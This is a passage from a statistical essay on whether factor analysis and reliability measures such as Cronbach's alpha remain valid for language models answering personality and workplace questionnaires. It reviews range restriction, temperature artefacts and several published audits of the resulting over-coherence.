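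Researchers use both designs. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) presents each question separately for several surveys, but for an American election survey it presents the questions in sequence and keeps the model's earlier answers in the prompt. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) compares the two designs by having each model describe its own tendencies and then act, either in one session or in separate calls. If the descriptions match the behaviour only when they are still in the model's context, the match is probably due to priming or surface consistency. A match that also appears across separate calls is better evidence of a stable tendency.

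Factor analysts could run the same comparison on correlations between items, but the difference between the designs would not exactly equal the first term, because earlier answers also change a prompt's *average* later answers and so affect the second term. When the rows are personas, correlations that remain when each item is asked in a separate call may come entirely from the persona text.

### Ten items in five populations

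Each invented population below answers ten items in separate calls. All ten items are alike and load equally on one factor. The correlation r between any two items is the common variance divided by an item's total variance, the standardised loading is √r, and alpha is 10r/(1 + 9r).

| Population | Common variance | Unique variance | Item variance | Correlation | Standardised loading | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
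| Starting point | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Both parts halved | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Common variance cut | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Unique variance cut | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Mostly unique variance | 0.05 | 1.45 | 1.50 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Halving both the shared and the unique variance changes neither the correlation nor alpha. Cutting only the unique variance doubles the correlation. Item variance falls to 0.50 in both cases, so an analyst who looked only at item variances couldn't tell the two populations apart. The last population varies the most but has almost no factor. In 400 rows, chance alone typically moves a correlation by about 0.05, more than the 0.03 the factor produces.

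Tuning can therefore weaken a factor by making the model respond less to its personas, which reduces common variance. It can also strengthen a factor if the model responds to personas as before but answers more consistently under each one, which reduces sampling noise. Even GPT-4o, which mostly repeated its answers in the test by Jang and colleagues, could have strong factors if its personas disagreed with one another in the same way on several items.

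The formula for the optimum of preference tuning can produce either result. In one example, equal numbers of outgoing and quiet personas answer several two-option items, with outgoing personas choosing A 70% of the time and quiet personas 30%. Any two of these items, answered in separate calls, correlate at 0.16. Applying the reward gap and β from the earlier 60/40 example multiplies the favoured answer's odds by about 148.

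If raters favour A for every persona, the two percentages become 99.7% and 98.5%, and the correlation drops to 0.004. If they favour whichever answer fits the persona, the percentages become 99.7% and 0.3%, and the correlation rises to 0.99. In this second case the variance of each item stays at 0.25, so the change can't be detected from the item variances. Real preference data could contain both pressures, since raters may like agreeable answers in general and also models that stay in character. The theory doesn't predict which pressure would have the larger effect.

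### Range restriction and selection

Psychologists have long studied a related problem, *range restriction*. A university might want to know how well its entrance exam predicts later grades, but only the students it admitted have grades. Their exam scores vary less than those of all applicants, so the correlation is lower. If r is the correlation among all applicants and u is the standard deviation of exam scores among admitted students divided by that among all applicants, the correlation among admitted students is

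r' = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If both variables are scaled to have variance 1 among all applicants, exam scores explain r² of the variance in grades, and the other 1 − r² is scatter. Selection shrinks the explained part to r²u² but does not change the scatter, so exam scores explain a smaller share of the remaining variance. With r = 0.5 and u = 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.28.

The derivation assumes that the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter everywhere, and that selection is on the exam score itself. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* (Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues, 2016) and R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* give the inverse formula, which estimates r from r'.

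The third population in the table is range restriction on a factor. Its common variance is a quarter of the starting value, so the factor's standard deviation has halved while the unique variance has stayed the same. Putting r = 0.63 and u = 0.5 into the formula gives 0.38, the loading in that row. A companion formula by Kelley and Otis does the same for reliability, and *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* uses it to correct ratings of employees:

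unrestricted reliability = 1 − u² × (1 − restricted reliability)

Here u is the ratio of the standard deviations of the total score. In the table, the variance of the ten-item total falls from 46 to 16, so u² is 0.35. An alpha of 0.63 then corresponds to an unrestricted alpha of 0.87. Neither formula fits the fourth population, because both assume that the unique variance didn't change.

Models' scores on ability tests can also vary too little. In *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation* (2024), the standard deviation of proficiency was 0.98 among American college students and between 0.29 and 0.58 among simulated respondents, depending on the model. If the narrower spread acted like range restriction, u would be between 0.30 and 0.59, and a correlation of 0.5 between proficiency and some other measure would fall to between 0.17 and 0.32. The standard deviations alone can't show whether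 it did, because noise may have shrunk too.

What happens to a whole factor solution when an analyst keeps only some of the respondents? Meredith (1964), in *Notes on Factorial Invariance*, showed that selection can leave the loadings unchanged. In the notation of the factor model, his later paper gives the covariance matrix of a selected group as

Σₛ = ΛΦₛΛ' + Ψ

The subscript s marks what selection changes. The loadings Λ and the unique variances Ψ are the same in every group, and only the variances and covariances of the factors, Φₛ, differ. (Standardised loadings can still change, as they do in the table, because they depend on the variance of the items.)

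This holds for selection on an outside variable, such as a persona's age, if at every age the leftovers e average zero, are uncorrelated with the factors and with each other, and have the same variances. If only those variances differ between ages, the loadings stay the same, but each age group has its own unique variances. The 1964 paper also requires that selection doesn't eliminate a dimension. In a group of equally sociable people, no analysis could recover the loadings on sociability.

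There is no such guarantee when rows are selected by their answers. In the five-row table near the start, sociability and orderliness were uncorrelated. Among the three rows with middling total scores (B, C and E), the summed sociability items correlate with the summed orderliness items at −0.87, because a row with a middling total can be high on one pair only if it is fairly low on the other. Meredith proves that his result can't cover selection on any function of the answers.

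Tuning differs from selection because it changes how the model answers for each persona but doesn't remove any personas. The researcher can give the same thousand descriptions to both the base and the tuned model. Tuning can also be described as selection among answers, since the optimum reweights each answer by its reward, but the theorem excludes selection that depends on the answer itself. Selection theory therefore doesn't guarantee that a tuned model has the same loadings as its base model, although it might.

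An analyst also can't simply undo the narrowing with a statistical correction. *Predictive validity of admission tests and educational attainment on preclinical academic performance* applies Lawley's multivariate correction to medical students, using the covariance matrix of all applicants as the unrestricted reference. For a tuned model, it isn't clear what group would correspond to the applicants. The base model and a human sample are both candidates, but using either would assume that tuning acted like selection.

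### A benchmark calibrated on people

*Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (Song and Hong, 2026) reports a real case in which variance fell sharply and alpha hardly moved. The study used data from 6,245 South Korean adults who rated 14 statements about digital skills, seven for computers and seven for mobile devices. They rated statements such as "I can send files on a PC to other people over the Internet" on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "very much". Song and Hong then had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, rate the same statements as 1,300 personas that matched the Korean population on age, education, region and sex.

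Each call contained one persona and one item, and each combination had its own random seed, so answers to different items were independent given the persona and the within-prompt covariance was zero by design. The model reasons briefly before it answers, which may itself narrow the answers. Song and Hong didn't compare it with a base model, so they can't tell how much of the narrowing comes from preference tuning. The items measure self-reported ability rather than performance.

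To compare people and personas on one scale, they used a *Rasch model*, which puts a person's skill and an item's difficulty on the same line. In their version, the log-odds of choosing category s over the one below it are

log(Pₛ / Pₛ₋₁) = θ − δᵢ − τₛ

where θ is the person's skill, δᵢ is the difficulty of item i, and τₛ is a threshold that all the items in a set share. They estimated the difficulties and thresholds from the human answers, fixed them, and used them to place the personas.

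| Measure | Computer, people | Computer, model | Mobile, people | Mobile, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of item variances, relative to people | 1 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Variance of total score, relative to people | 1 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Standard deviation of estimated skill | 3.97 | 2.44 | 2.88 | 2.12 |
| Answers in the lowest category | 21.5% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 0.3% |
| Cronbach's alpha | .965 | .944 | .938 | .937 |

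Alpha depends only on the ratio of the first two rows. For the mobile items, both variances fell to 51% of the human values, so the ratio and alpha barely changed. This case is close to the halved population in the invented table.

For the computer items, the total score lost slightly more variance than the items did. When alpha is already high, a small change in it can accompany a larger change in the correlations. If the seven items were equal, the drop in alpha from .965 to .944 would mean that the average correlation fell from about 0.80 to 0.71. Common variance would have fallen to roughly 40% of the human level and unique variance to roughly 65%. The survey audit *Plausible but Not Valid* also found low variance together with high consistency across 37 models.

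To test whether a narrower group of people would have produced the same results, Song and Hong simulated answers from the human Rasch model, matching the average and spread of skill to the personas'. Alpha fell by about .055 on both sets of items, compared with .021 and .001 in the language model's actual answers. From the fall in total-score variance alone, the Kelley–Otis formula similarly predicts an alpha of about .915 for the computer items and .878 for the mobile ones. The language model's answers were more consistent than either calculation predicts, which suggests that noise shrank along with the differences between personas.

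Two other checks support this explanation. When all the answers for 200 personas were generated three times, the variance in the same persona's estimated skill across the three runs was 38% of what the human-calibrated model implies for the computer items and 34% for the mobile items.

They also computed *infit*, which compares how far answers stray from the Rasch model's predictions with how far chance alone should make them stray. The expected value is about 1, and a low value means the answers are too predictable. In the language model's data, 12 of the 14 items had an infit between 0.45 and 0.68, while no item in the human data was below 0.80.

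The other two items, on scanning for malware, had high infit values of 1.46 and 1.78. People found malware scanning the hardest task in both sets, and relative to the other items, it was about 1.8 units harder for the language model than for people. Selecting less varied people would not have changed an item's difficulty this way, at least if the model fitted to people's responses holds in every group.

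The clearest difference from selection appeared when Song and Hong added facts about Internet access and use to the personas. Of the people who had not used the Internet in the past month, 69% chose "not at all" for every computer item. None of the 25 personas described the same way did. The model mostly chose "not really" for them, and gave "not at all" in 17% of its answers, compared with 78% for the people. With only 25 personas, the percentages are rough, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. But the persona set included low-skill respondents this time, and the model still gave milder answers for them than people in the same situation did.

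## Repeated answers that cannot be factored

If an item has the same answer in every row, its correlations with other items are undefined. Some programs stop when the data include such an item, and others drop it and continue. Dropping such items removes the ones the model answers most consistently.

Nearly constant items are more dangerous, because the software does return a number.

### Two stray rows among 400

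Suppose a model answers two items 400 times on a five-point scale. Both answers are 1 in 398 of the rows, and each of the other two rows contains at least one 5.

| Where the stray 5s fall | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Both items, both rows | 1.00 |
| First item in both rows, second item in one of them | 0.71 |
| First item in one row, second item in the other | −0.003 |

Each line of the table differs from the one above it by one answer. An analyst who sees only "r = 0.71, n = 400" would think the correlation is strong and precisely estimated, although 398 of the 400 rows contribute almost nothing to it.

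If the model fills in the whole questionnaire in one call, a run that departs from the usual answers will often do so on many items at once. The nearly constant items then correlate strongly with each other, and the analysis yields a factor that reflects only one or two unusual runs.

Analysts of rating scales often use *polychoric* correlations, which treat each rating as a coarse reading of a continuous, normally distributed variable. The software sets the cut points between categories from the share of answers in each, then finds the correlation that best reproduces the cross-table of two items. Sparse categories make this very unstable. For example, if 2 of 400 rows are high on one item and 40 are high on another, the polychoric correlation is 1 when both of the 2 rows are among the 40 and −1 when neither is. Chance alone would produce no overlap about 80% of the time. The ordinary correlations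 in these two cases are 0.21 and −0.02. Many programs avoid such extremes by adding a small constant to empty cells, but the result then depends on the constant. Because the software estimates each pair separately, the full matrix may also be one that no real set of variables could produce.

Near-duplicate items cause a different problem for several common methods, which need the inverse of the correlation matrix. The diagonal entries of that inverse are 1/(1 − SMC), where the squared multiple correlation (SMC) is the share of an item's variance that the other items predict. At an SMC of 0.9 the entry is 10, and at 0.999 it is 1,000, so tiny errors in the correlations become large errors in the result. If two items match in every row, the inverse doesn't exist.

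### Impossible estimates

Estimation programs adjust the loadings step by step until the fit stops improving. With an unstable matrix, they may never reach that point and so produce no solution, or they may reach a solution that makes no sense.

Three items in a one-factor model might have correlations of 0.8 between items 1 and 2, 0.8 between items 1 and 3, and 0.5 between items 2 and 3. Since each correlation is the product of two loadings, the squared loading of item 1 must be 0.8 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.28. The factor would explain 128% of the item's variance, leaving a unique variance of −0.28. Statisticians call this a *Heywood case*. *Maximum softly penalised likelihood in factor analysis* (2025) notes that removing the offending item often just produces a Heywood case in one of the remaining items.

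Correlations between factors can also come out above 1. Suppose a theory assigns two items to each of two traits. Items for the same trait correlate at 0.5, and items for different traits at 0.6. The squared loadings are then 0.5, and the correlation between the factors must be 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. The answers vary a good deal in this example, but the value is impossible because the theory groups the items in a way that doesn't match the data.

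### Three GPT models and two questionnaires

Peereboom and colleagues encountered most of these failures in one study of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, all since superseded. They asked each model for 401 completed questionnaires and compared the usable ones with answers from 365 people in the UK.

One prompt contained both questionnaires. The HEXACO-60 uses a five-point scale and has ten items for each of six traits: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. The Dark Side of Humanity Scale has 42 items on a six-point scale and covers successful psychopathy, grandiose entitlement, sadistic cruelty and entitlement rage. Its developers published it in December 2021, after the training data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ended, so neither model could have memorised it. The researchers drew each run's temperature at random between 0 and 1.

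Before extracting factors, they checked whether the data were suitable. *Bartlett's test* asks whether all the correlations could be zero. The *Kaiser–Meyer–Olkin index* (KMO) is

KMO = Σr² / (Σr² + Σq²)

where r is the correlation between two items and q is what remains of it after removing everything the two share with the other items. Peereboom and colleagues required a KMO above 0.6, and treated an SMC above 0.9 as a sign of near-duplicate items.

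| | People | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable questionnaires | 365 | 399 | 387 | 401 |
| HEXACO, standard deviations of trait scores | 0.54–0.71 | 0.15–0.52 | 0.24–0.36 | 0.11–0.14 |
| HEXACO, Bartlett and KMO | pass | pass | pass | not computable |
| HEXACO, confirmatory model | mediocre fit | factor correlations above 1 | no convergence | not possible |
| Dark scale, Bartlett | pass | pass | pass | not computable |
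| Dark scale, KMO | pass | fail | fail | not computable |
| Sadistic cruelty, mean (standard deviation) | 1.15 (0.36) | 1.68 (1.66) | 1.01 (0.18) | 1.00 (0) |

GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in every run of both questionnaires, which ruled out any factor analysis. It answered "not at all like me" to every item on sadistic cruelty in all 401 runs.

For the other two models, the researchers dropped the dark scale because its data failed the KMO test and continued with the HEXACO. The confirmatory model did not fit the human data well either. Its comparative fit index (CFI), which measures how much better a model fits than one that treats the items as unrelated, was 0.75, below 0.90, a common minimum. But the human data still gave an interpretable solution.

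Exploratory analysis produced seven factors each for people and GPT-4, and five for GPT-3.5. The human factors mostly matched the theory. In both GPT models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, where agreeing means less of the trait. Two of GPT-4's smaller factors contained only items that belong together, from honesty-humility and emotionality, but very few of them.

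A factor of reverse-scored items could arise if the model leaned towards agreement in some runs and disagreement in others, whatever the statement. Because the researchers flipped the scores on the reversed items, this tendency would shift those scores in the opposite direction from the rest. Peereboom and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### No trait, or no variation?

Peereboom and colleagues conclude that these questionnaires do not validly measure the same traits in language models as in people, and that the traits "may not even exist" in the models. The first conclusion is well supported for these models and prompts. A failed factor analysis is not enough evidence for the second, and the analysis failed for different reasons across the three models.

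GPT-4 Turbo's answers on cruelty are consistent with a very stable disposition. A kind person who answered the same questions 401 times would also say "not at all like me" every time, and those answers would have no factor structure. But a model trained to deny cruelty would give the same answers whether or not it behaved kindly. Factor analysis can't distinguish these cases because the answers don't vary.

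GPT-4's scores on the dark scale did vary, but apparently in very few runs. If one run averaged about 4.5 on sadistic cruelty and the other 386 averaged 1, the mean would be 1.01 and the standard deviation 0.18, as reported. Two or three runs with smaller deviations would also fit. GPT-4's scores on the four dark traits also had almost identical correlations with honesty-humility (−0.22 to −0.24), as one would expect if the same few runs deviated on all four. People show negative correlations too (−0.33 to −0.57), but Peereboom and colleagues warn against treating this similarity as evidence that the questionnaires work.

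GPT-3.5's scores on sadistic cruelty, by contrast, varied almost as much as their mean allowed. Their standard deviation was 1.66, and the maximum for a mean of 1.68 on this scale is 1.71. The model must have answered in a nearly all-or-nothing way, roughly as if it had chosen the top option throughout in 54 of its 399 runs and the bottom option throughout in the rest. All four dark traits have almost the same mean and standard deviation, so the same runs were probably extreme on all of them.

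The dark-scale data look more like one overwhelming direction of variation than like none, although the researchers interpret the failed KMO as a lack of any underlying factor. The items passed Bartlett's test, so they were correlated. Some also failed the check for near-duplicates, which can themselves lower the KMO because two duplicates stay correlated after the analyst removes what they share with the other items.

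Lack of variation does not explain GPT-3.5's HEXACO results well. Its conscientiousness scores varied almost as much as people's (0.51 against 0.54), and a factor correlation above 1 suggests that items were grouped wrongly. This is fairly good evidence that the differences between runs did not follow the six traits. But it doesn't show that a trait is absent, because a trait that stays constant from run to run contributes nothing to those differences.

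Peereboom and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They acknowledge that if a model is more like an individual than a population, its latent structure can't be adequately estimated, because that requires variation in the trait. They argue that even then, the dark traits should still correlate with honesty-humility in the usual direction. That doesn't follow, because those correlations are also calculated across runs, and among the people who took cognitive tests on about 100 days, correlations between people were poor predictors of one person's fluctuations.

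### Temperature as an artificial factor

Mixing rows sampled at different temperatures makes the items correlate for a reason unrelated to personality. A higher temperature makes the model depart from its usual answers more often on all the items.

Suppose a model answers 60 two-option items in separate calls and, at temperature 1, gives its usual answer to each item with 80% probability. At temperature 0.5 that probability rises to 94%, and near 0 the usual answer is practically certain. If the researcher spreads the temperatures evenly between 0 and 1, any two items correlate at about 0.07, even though they are independent at each fixed temperature. Over 60 items, this weak correlation gives a Cronbach's alpha of about 0.81, so a questionnaire could look reliable even though it measures only the temperature setting.

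The sign of the correlations depends on the model's usual answers. If the usual answer is high for some items and low for others, raising the temperature lowers scores on the first group and raises scores on the second, so the two groups correlate negatively. A model that usually gives the most flattering answer would appear to have a broad factor of good character, with low-temperature runs scoring highest on it.

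To check whether mixed temperatures caused the strange factors, Peereboom and colleagues collected another 401 responses per model at each of ten fixed temperatures, from 0.1 to 1.0. They again found no sensible factor structure, so mixed temperatures were not the only cause, although they may have contributed to the original factors. The repeats at higher temperatures are more informative, because many items were probably constant or close to it at 0.1.

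### Invented students and repeated prompts

Two later studies also analysed the answers of one model at a time and got quite different results. In one of them, the model was not answering for itself.

In *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines*, Vogelsmeier, Oliveira and colleagues (2025) used the 44-item Motivated Strategies for Learning Questionnaire, which covers intrinsic value, self-efficacy, test anxiety, cognitive strategies and self-regulation. They prompted each of five models to generate students with a name, age, country, ethnicity, disability status and field of study, and to rate all the items for each student on a seven-point scale. Each call produced ten students, and the prompt instructed the model to keep each student's answers consistent with the profile. They aimed for 1,000 students per model and obtained between 606 and 984 usable records.

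In a confirmatory analysis, none of the five models' answers fitted either of two published structures, with four or five factors. In the exploratory analysis, the answers from Gemini 2 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest to theory. Most items for the same aspect loaded together, and the reverse-coded items loaded in the opposite direction, as they should. The factors for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Large were more diffuse, and the reversed items did not load correctly.

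Vogelsmeier and colleagues rate Gemini highest because its answers varied a lot and had four factors, like some human samples. But Gemini's factors differ from those in the published four-factor version, which merges cognitive strategies with self-regulation. Gemini's main factor also included intrinsic value, and a second factor combined test anxiety with self-efficacy in opposite directions, so two factors covered most of the five aspects. Gemini's greater variation also did not give it a better fit to the theory. GPT-4o's answers varied much less (standard deviations of 0.52 to 0.66 for the five aspects, against 1.59 to 1.85 for Gemini), yet its CFI for the five-factor model was slightly higher, at 0.83 against 0.81.

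Even a good match would have been weak evidence of traits in the model. The prompt asked for different students who each answer consistently, and models are good at identifying what an item measures. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), models judged whether an item measured a given trait or value, with average F1 scores (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.69 to 0.83 across questionnaires. A model with this ability could write plausible answers for an anxious student without being anxious in any sense.

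*Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation* (Münker, 2025) used no profiles. Six open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families each answered the Humor Styles Questionnaire 1,000 times. The questionnaire has 32 items, eight for each of four styles: affiliative, self-enhancing, aggressive and self-defeating. Each item had its own prompt. In one condition the model saw only that prompt, and in the other it also saw the previous five questions and its answers to them.

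Münker used exploratory graph analysis, which finds clusters in a network of partial correlations, to look for groups of items. The human data split into the four styles, but no model's data did. In each condition, two of the six models could not be analyzed because they had items whose answers never varied: Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B without earlier answers in view, and both Llama models with them.

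| | Cronbach's alpha, range over the four styles |
|---|---|
| 1,071 people | 0.79–0.84 |
| Random numbers | 0.07–0.13 |
| Six models, no earlier answers in view | 0.01–0.21 |
| Mistral 7B, five earlier answers in view | 0.46–0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, five earlier answers in view | 0.30–0.55 |
| Other four models, five earlier answers in view | 0.06–0.24 |

The failure was inevitable when the prompts did not include earlier answers, because separate calls with identical prompts leave no true correlation between items. The graph analysis still divided the items into four to seven clusters, depending on the model, which is a good reason not to interpret clusters just because the software produces them.

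The condition with earlier answers is a fairer test because real correlations were possible. Mistral 7B's answers clearly had them, but its items formed two clusters that mixed the styles. The order of the items may explain this. The items rotate through the four styles, so the five earlier answers shown to the model always included every style. A tendency to repeat recent ratings would therefore have linked items across styles as easily as within them.

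Münker also measured the similarity between pairs of correlation matrices, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern. Random samples of 100 people had an average similarity of 0.82 to one another. The model most similar to the full human sample was Qwen 2.5 7B with earlier answers in context, at 0.16. The similarity between two patterns of pure noise would typically be about 0.045 above or below zero, so even Qwen's match is small, and most of the similarities between models are too close to zero to support claims about model families.

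### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the GPT study's design on current models, but recent work suggests that simply repeating the same questions would often fail even sooner. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) asked a system named JEV the same questions 30 times and found an intraclass correlation of 0.997, so almost none of the variance came from the repeats. The study therefore used 12 matched personas as its sample instead of counting repeated calls as independent observations. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) drew 200 answers to each of its short descriptions of people and situations, and the instruction-tuned models' answers still varied less than those of human respondents.

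Newer models do better when each row of answers is based on information about a different real person. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) gave models data about individuals, such as demographics or results from experiments on reasoning biases, and had them answer a Big Five questionnaire as those individuals. With Gemma 4, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.5 Plus, the items often fell into the same five groups as in the human data, though in some cases only after the researchers removed one or more items. With one type of input, Qwen 3.5 Plus did not reproduce the human grouping.

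In *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026), language models received some of a real respondent's answers and filled in the missing ones. A confirmatory model then fitted about as well as it did in human data, except where it failed to converge. But some of the structure behind that fit may come from the real respondents' answers, and a good fit does not show how much the language models contributed.

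## Personas in tuned models: less spread, stronger correlations

Giving each row a different persona usually produces enough variation to compute correlations. The effect is clearest in *decision models*, language models that return a probability for each point of a rating scale instead of writing text. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) sent 13 of these models the same 68 questionnaire items 100 times without describing a respondent. Most of the models are deterministic and returned the same 68 answers every time. When each request included a different persona, all 14 models in the study produced at least 80 distinct rows out of 100.

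Items in such data tend to correlate more strongly than they do in a human sample that answered the same questionnaire, a problem called *over-coherence*. It is harder to notice than a lack of variation because the software runs normally and the scales look reliable.

### Two audits of one employee survey

The most detailed evidence comes from *Plausible but Not Valid*, by the same two researchers, which compares 37 language models with 263 Lithuanian employees. The employees answered 68 items from four questionnaires, on attitudes to change, engagement with change at work, engagement with the work itself, and job performance. Each questionnaire has three subscales. Each model answered as 100 of the employees, with one call per employee covering all 68 items. The persona consisted of eleven facts about the employee, such as age, education, position and how relevant recent changes at work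 had been to them. The models saw none of the employees' answers.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė later extended the comparison to 47 models that write out their answers, as well as the decision models. The extension uses the same human data, and 36 of its 47 sets of written answers come from the first audit, so the two audits aren't independent evidence. Neither includes a base model, so they can't show whether tuning caused their results.

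| Measure | People | Typical language model | Number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of a job-performance item, relative to people | 1 | 0.55 | 37 |
| Standard deviation of a work-engagement item, relative to people | 1 | 0.47 | 37 |
| Average correlation between items | 0.22 | 0.36 | 47 |
| Share of variance in the largest direction | 28% | 49% | 47 |
| Median Cronbach's alpha of the 12 subscales | 0.81 | 0.88 | 47 |
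| Pairs of subscales too similar to count as separate | 33% | 67% | 37 |

The fourth row uses the *eigenvalues* of the correlation matrix, which divide the total variance of the standardised items among uncorrelated directions, with the largest first. In the typical model, the first direction accounts for about half of the variance in the 68 items. Among the 100 employees whose profiles the models received, the average correlation was 0.25 and the first direction accounted for 33% of the variance, so the gap is slightly smaller when the comparison uses the same people.

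The last row uses the *heterotrait–monotrait ratio* (HTMT), which is the average correlation between items from two different subscales divided by the average correlation between items from the same subscale. By convention, two subscales with a ratio above 0.85 are too similar to count as measures of different things. Four of the 12 pairs fail this test in human data, so these questionnaires don't separate their subscales perfectly even in people. Only one of the 37 models, Qwen 3.5 397B, matched the human failure rate, and Mistral Large 3 failed on 11 of the 12 pairs. Some ratios were undefined for eight models, which means that some of their items varied too little even with personas.

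*Plausible but Not Valid* also fitted a *bifactor model*, in which one general factor affects every item of a questionnaire and each further factor affects only one subscale. On the job performance questionnaire, the general factor accounted for 45% of the common variance in people and an average of 58% in the models. Its share was also 8 to 10 percentage points higher in the models on the other three questionnaires.

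The newest models don't seem to give more varied answers. The 11 released after the first audit had a median item standard deviation of 0.46 relative to people, compared with 0.56 for the 36 older models. This is only weak evidence of a decline, because the difference isn't significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

### Why alpha rose when the spread fell

Alpha was higher in the models than in people for 79% of combinations of model and subscale. *Plausible but Not Valid* attributes this to the restricted range of the models' answers, reasoning that less variable answers are automatically more consistent. But ordinary range restriction lowers alpha, because it reduces the variance that items share without reducing their unique variance.

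A rough calculation shows that items correlated more strongly in the models than in humans, even though they varied less. The 12 subscales average between five and six items, so the calculation uses a subscale of six equal items, each with a human variance of 1. The median human alpha of 0.81 then corresponds to a correlation of 0.42 between items. In the 47 models, the median item standard deviation was 0.54, a variance of 0.29, and the median alpha of 0.88 corresponds to a correlation of 0.55.

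| | Item variance | Common variance | Unique variance | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Typical language model | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| People with no differences on the factor | 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 | 0 |

Common variance fell to about 39% of the human value and unique variance to about 22%. The split is approximate because it combines medians from different models and subscales, but unique variance must have shrunk whatever the exact split. Range restriction on the factor can't lower item variance below 0.58, even if it removes every difference between respondents, and the typical model's item variance was only half that. Since alpha rose, unique variance must also have shrunk by a larger proportion than common variance.

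Part of the missing unique variance is sampling noise, because a model's repeated answers for one persona barely differ. The rest would be the small differences between a real person's answers to similar items. An employee might work very efficiently but plan badly, whereas a model answering as a generally good employee may give high ratings for both.

*Plausible but Not Valid* similarly proposes that the model reduces a persona to a single direction, such as "hardworking", and applies it across subscales. It also suggests that a model may reuse an earlier rating when later items in the same call have similar wording. The audit tests neither idea because it computed these statistics only for questionnaires that the model completed in a single call.

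### Is the factor structure better than chance?

Researchers often compare two factor solutions with *Tucker's φ* (phi), the congruence coefficient. For a factor in one sample and a factor in another, it is

φ = Σab / √(Σa² × Σb²)

where a and b are the loadings of the same item in the two samples, and the sums run over items. The value is 1 if the two sets of loadings are proportional. By convention, 0.85 or more is a fair match and 0.95 or more means the factors are the same.

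These thresholds can mislead when all the items load on a factor in the same direction. Suppose four items have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 in people, and 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in a model. The order is reversed, yet φ is 0.94. With several factors, the analyst must also first decide which factor in one sample corresponds to which in the other. Searching for the best match raises φ even when the loadings are unrelated.

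*Plausible but Not Valid* therefore compares each φ with a *permutation null*, the range of values expected by chance. The researchers extracted three factors from a model's answers, shuffled the item labels on the loadings, matched the factors to the human ones again and recalculated φ. They did this 500 times for each model and questionnaire. If fewer than about 5% of the shuffled values reach the real one, the model's loadings resemble the human ones more closely than chance would explain.

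| Questionnaire | Average φ | Average φ after shuffling | Models better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 37 |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |

Work engagement had the highest average φ, but ten models did no better on it than shuffled loadings. One of them, Nemotron 3 Super, had a φ of 0.856, which would normally count as a fair match. The result for job performance is much more convincing because all 30 models with a usable factor solution beat chance. The other seven had none.

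The audit attributes the high chance values for work engagement to its 17 items and three factors. That can't be the whole explanation, because job performance has 18 items and three factors but a chance value of only 0.37. A likelier cause is the general factor, which is much stronger in people's answers to work engagement and the other two questionnaires than in their answers to job performance. When nearly every item loads positively, shuffling the items changes little. If this is the cause, over-coherence makes a high φ easier to reach and less informative, and the permutation test matters most for models with a very strong general factor.

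A model that fails the test may still have some of the human structure. With 100 rows and three factors, the loadings are imprecise, so the test could easily miss a weak resemblance.

### A comparison with no language model

The first audit also measures how much a language model adds beyond a simple statistical procedure. The most informative comparison is with a *Gaussian copula*, which draws correlated values from a normal distribution, one for each item, and converts them into ratings so that each item has the same mix of answers as in the human data. The correlations between items also come from the human data. The copula has no information about what any item means.

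*Plausible but Not Valid* scores the results by combining five kinds of similarity to the human sample: the mix of answers to each item, the pattern of correlations, the alpha of one questionnaire, an indirect effect of attitudes on performance, and differences between demographic groups. Out of a maximum of 1, the real answers of the 100 sampled employees scored 0.89, a copula based on the other 163 employees scored 0.82, and the best language model scored 0.81.

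This comparison favours the copula in two ways. The copula is fitted to human answers, whereas the language models are given none, and the 163 employees it is fitted to are also part of the sample that defines the score. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė addressed the second problem by scoring everything against the other 100 employees alone. The copula's average then fell to 0.75, while further samples of 100 real employees averaged 0.79 and the best language model reached 0.84. Since this score puts a language model above real people, it isn't a good way to rank the two, at least with samples this small.

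The ranking changes partly because the score hardly penalises over-coherence. Its correlation component measures whether the same pairs of items have relatively high or low correlations in both datasets, so it stays the same if every correlation rises by the same amount. A model can therefore score well on this component even if its correlations are much too strong. The best language models matched the 100 employees slightly better on it than a second human sample did (0.78 against 0.73).

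The copula has no traits, yet in the later audit the version based on other employees matched the human factors more closely than the typical language model did, with a median φ of 0.91 compared with 0.82. Human-like factors in simulated answers therefore show that the generator reproduces human correlations, but they don't show that it has a personality.

### More spread without more structure

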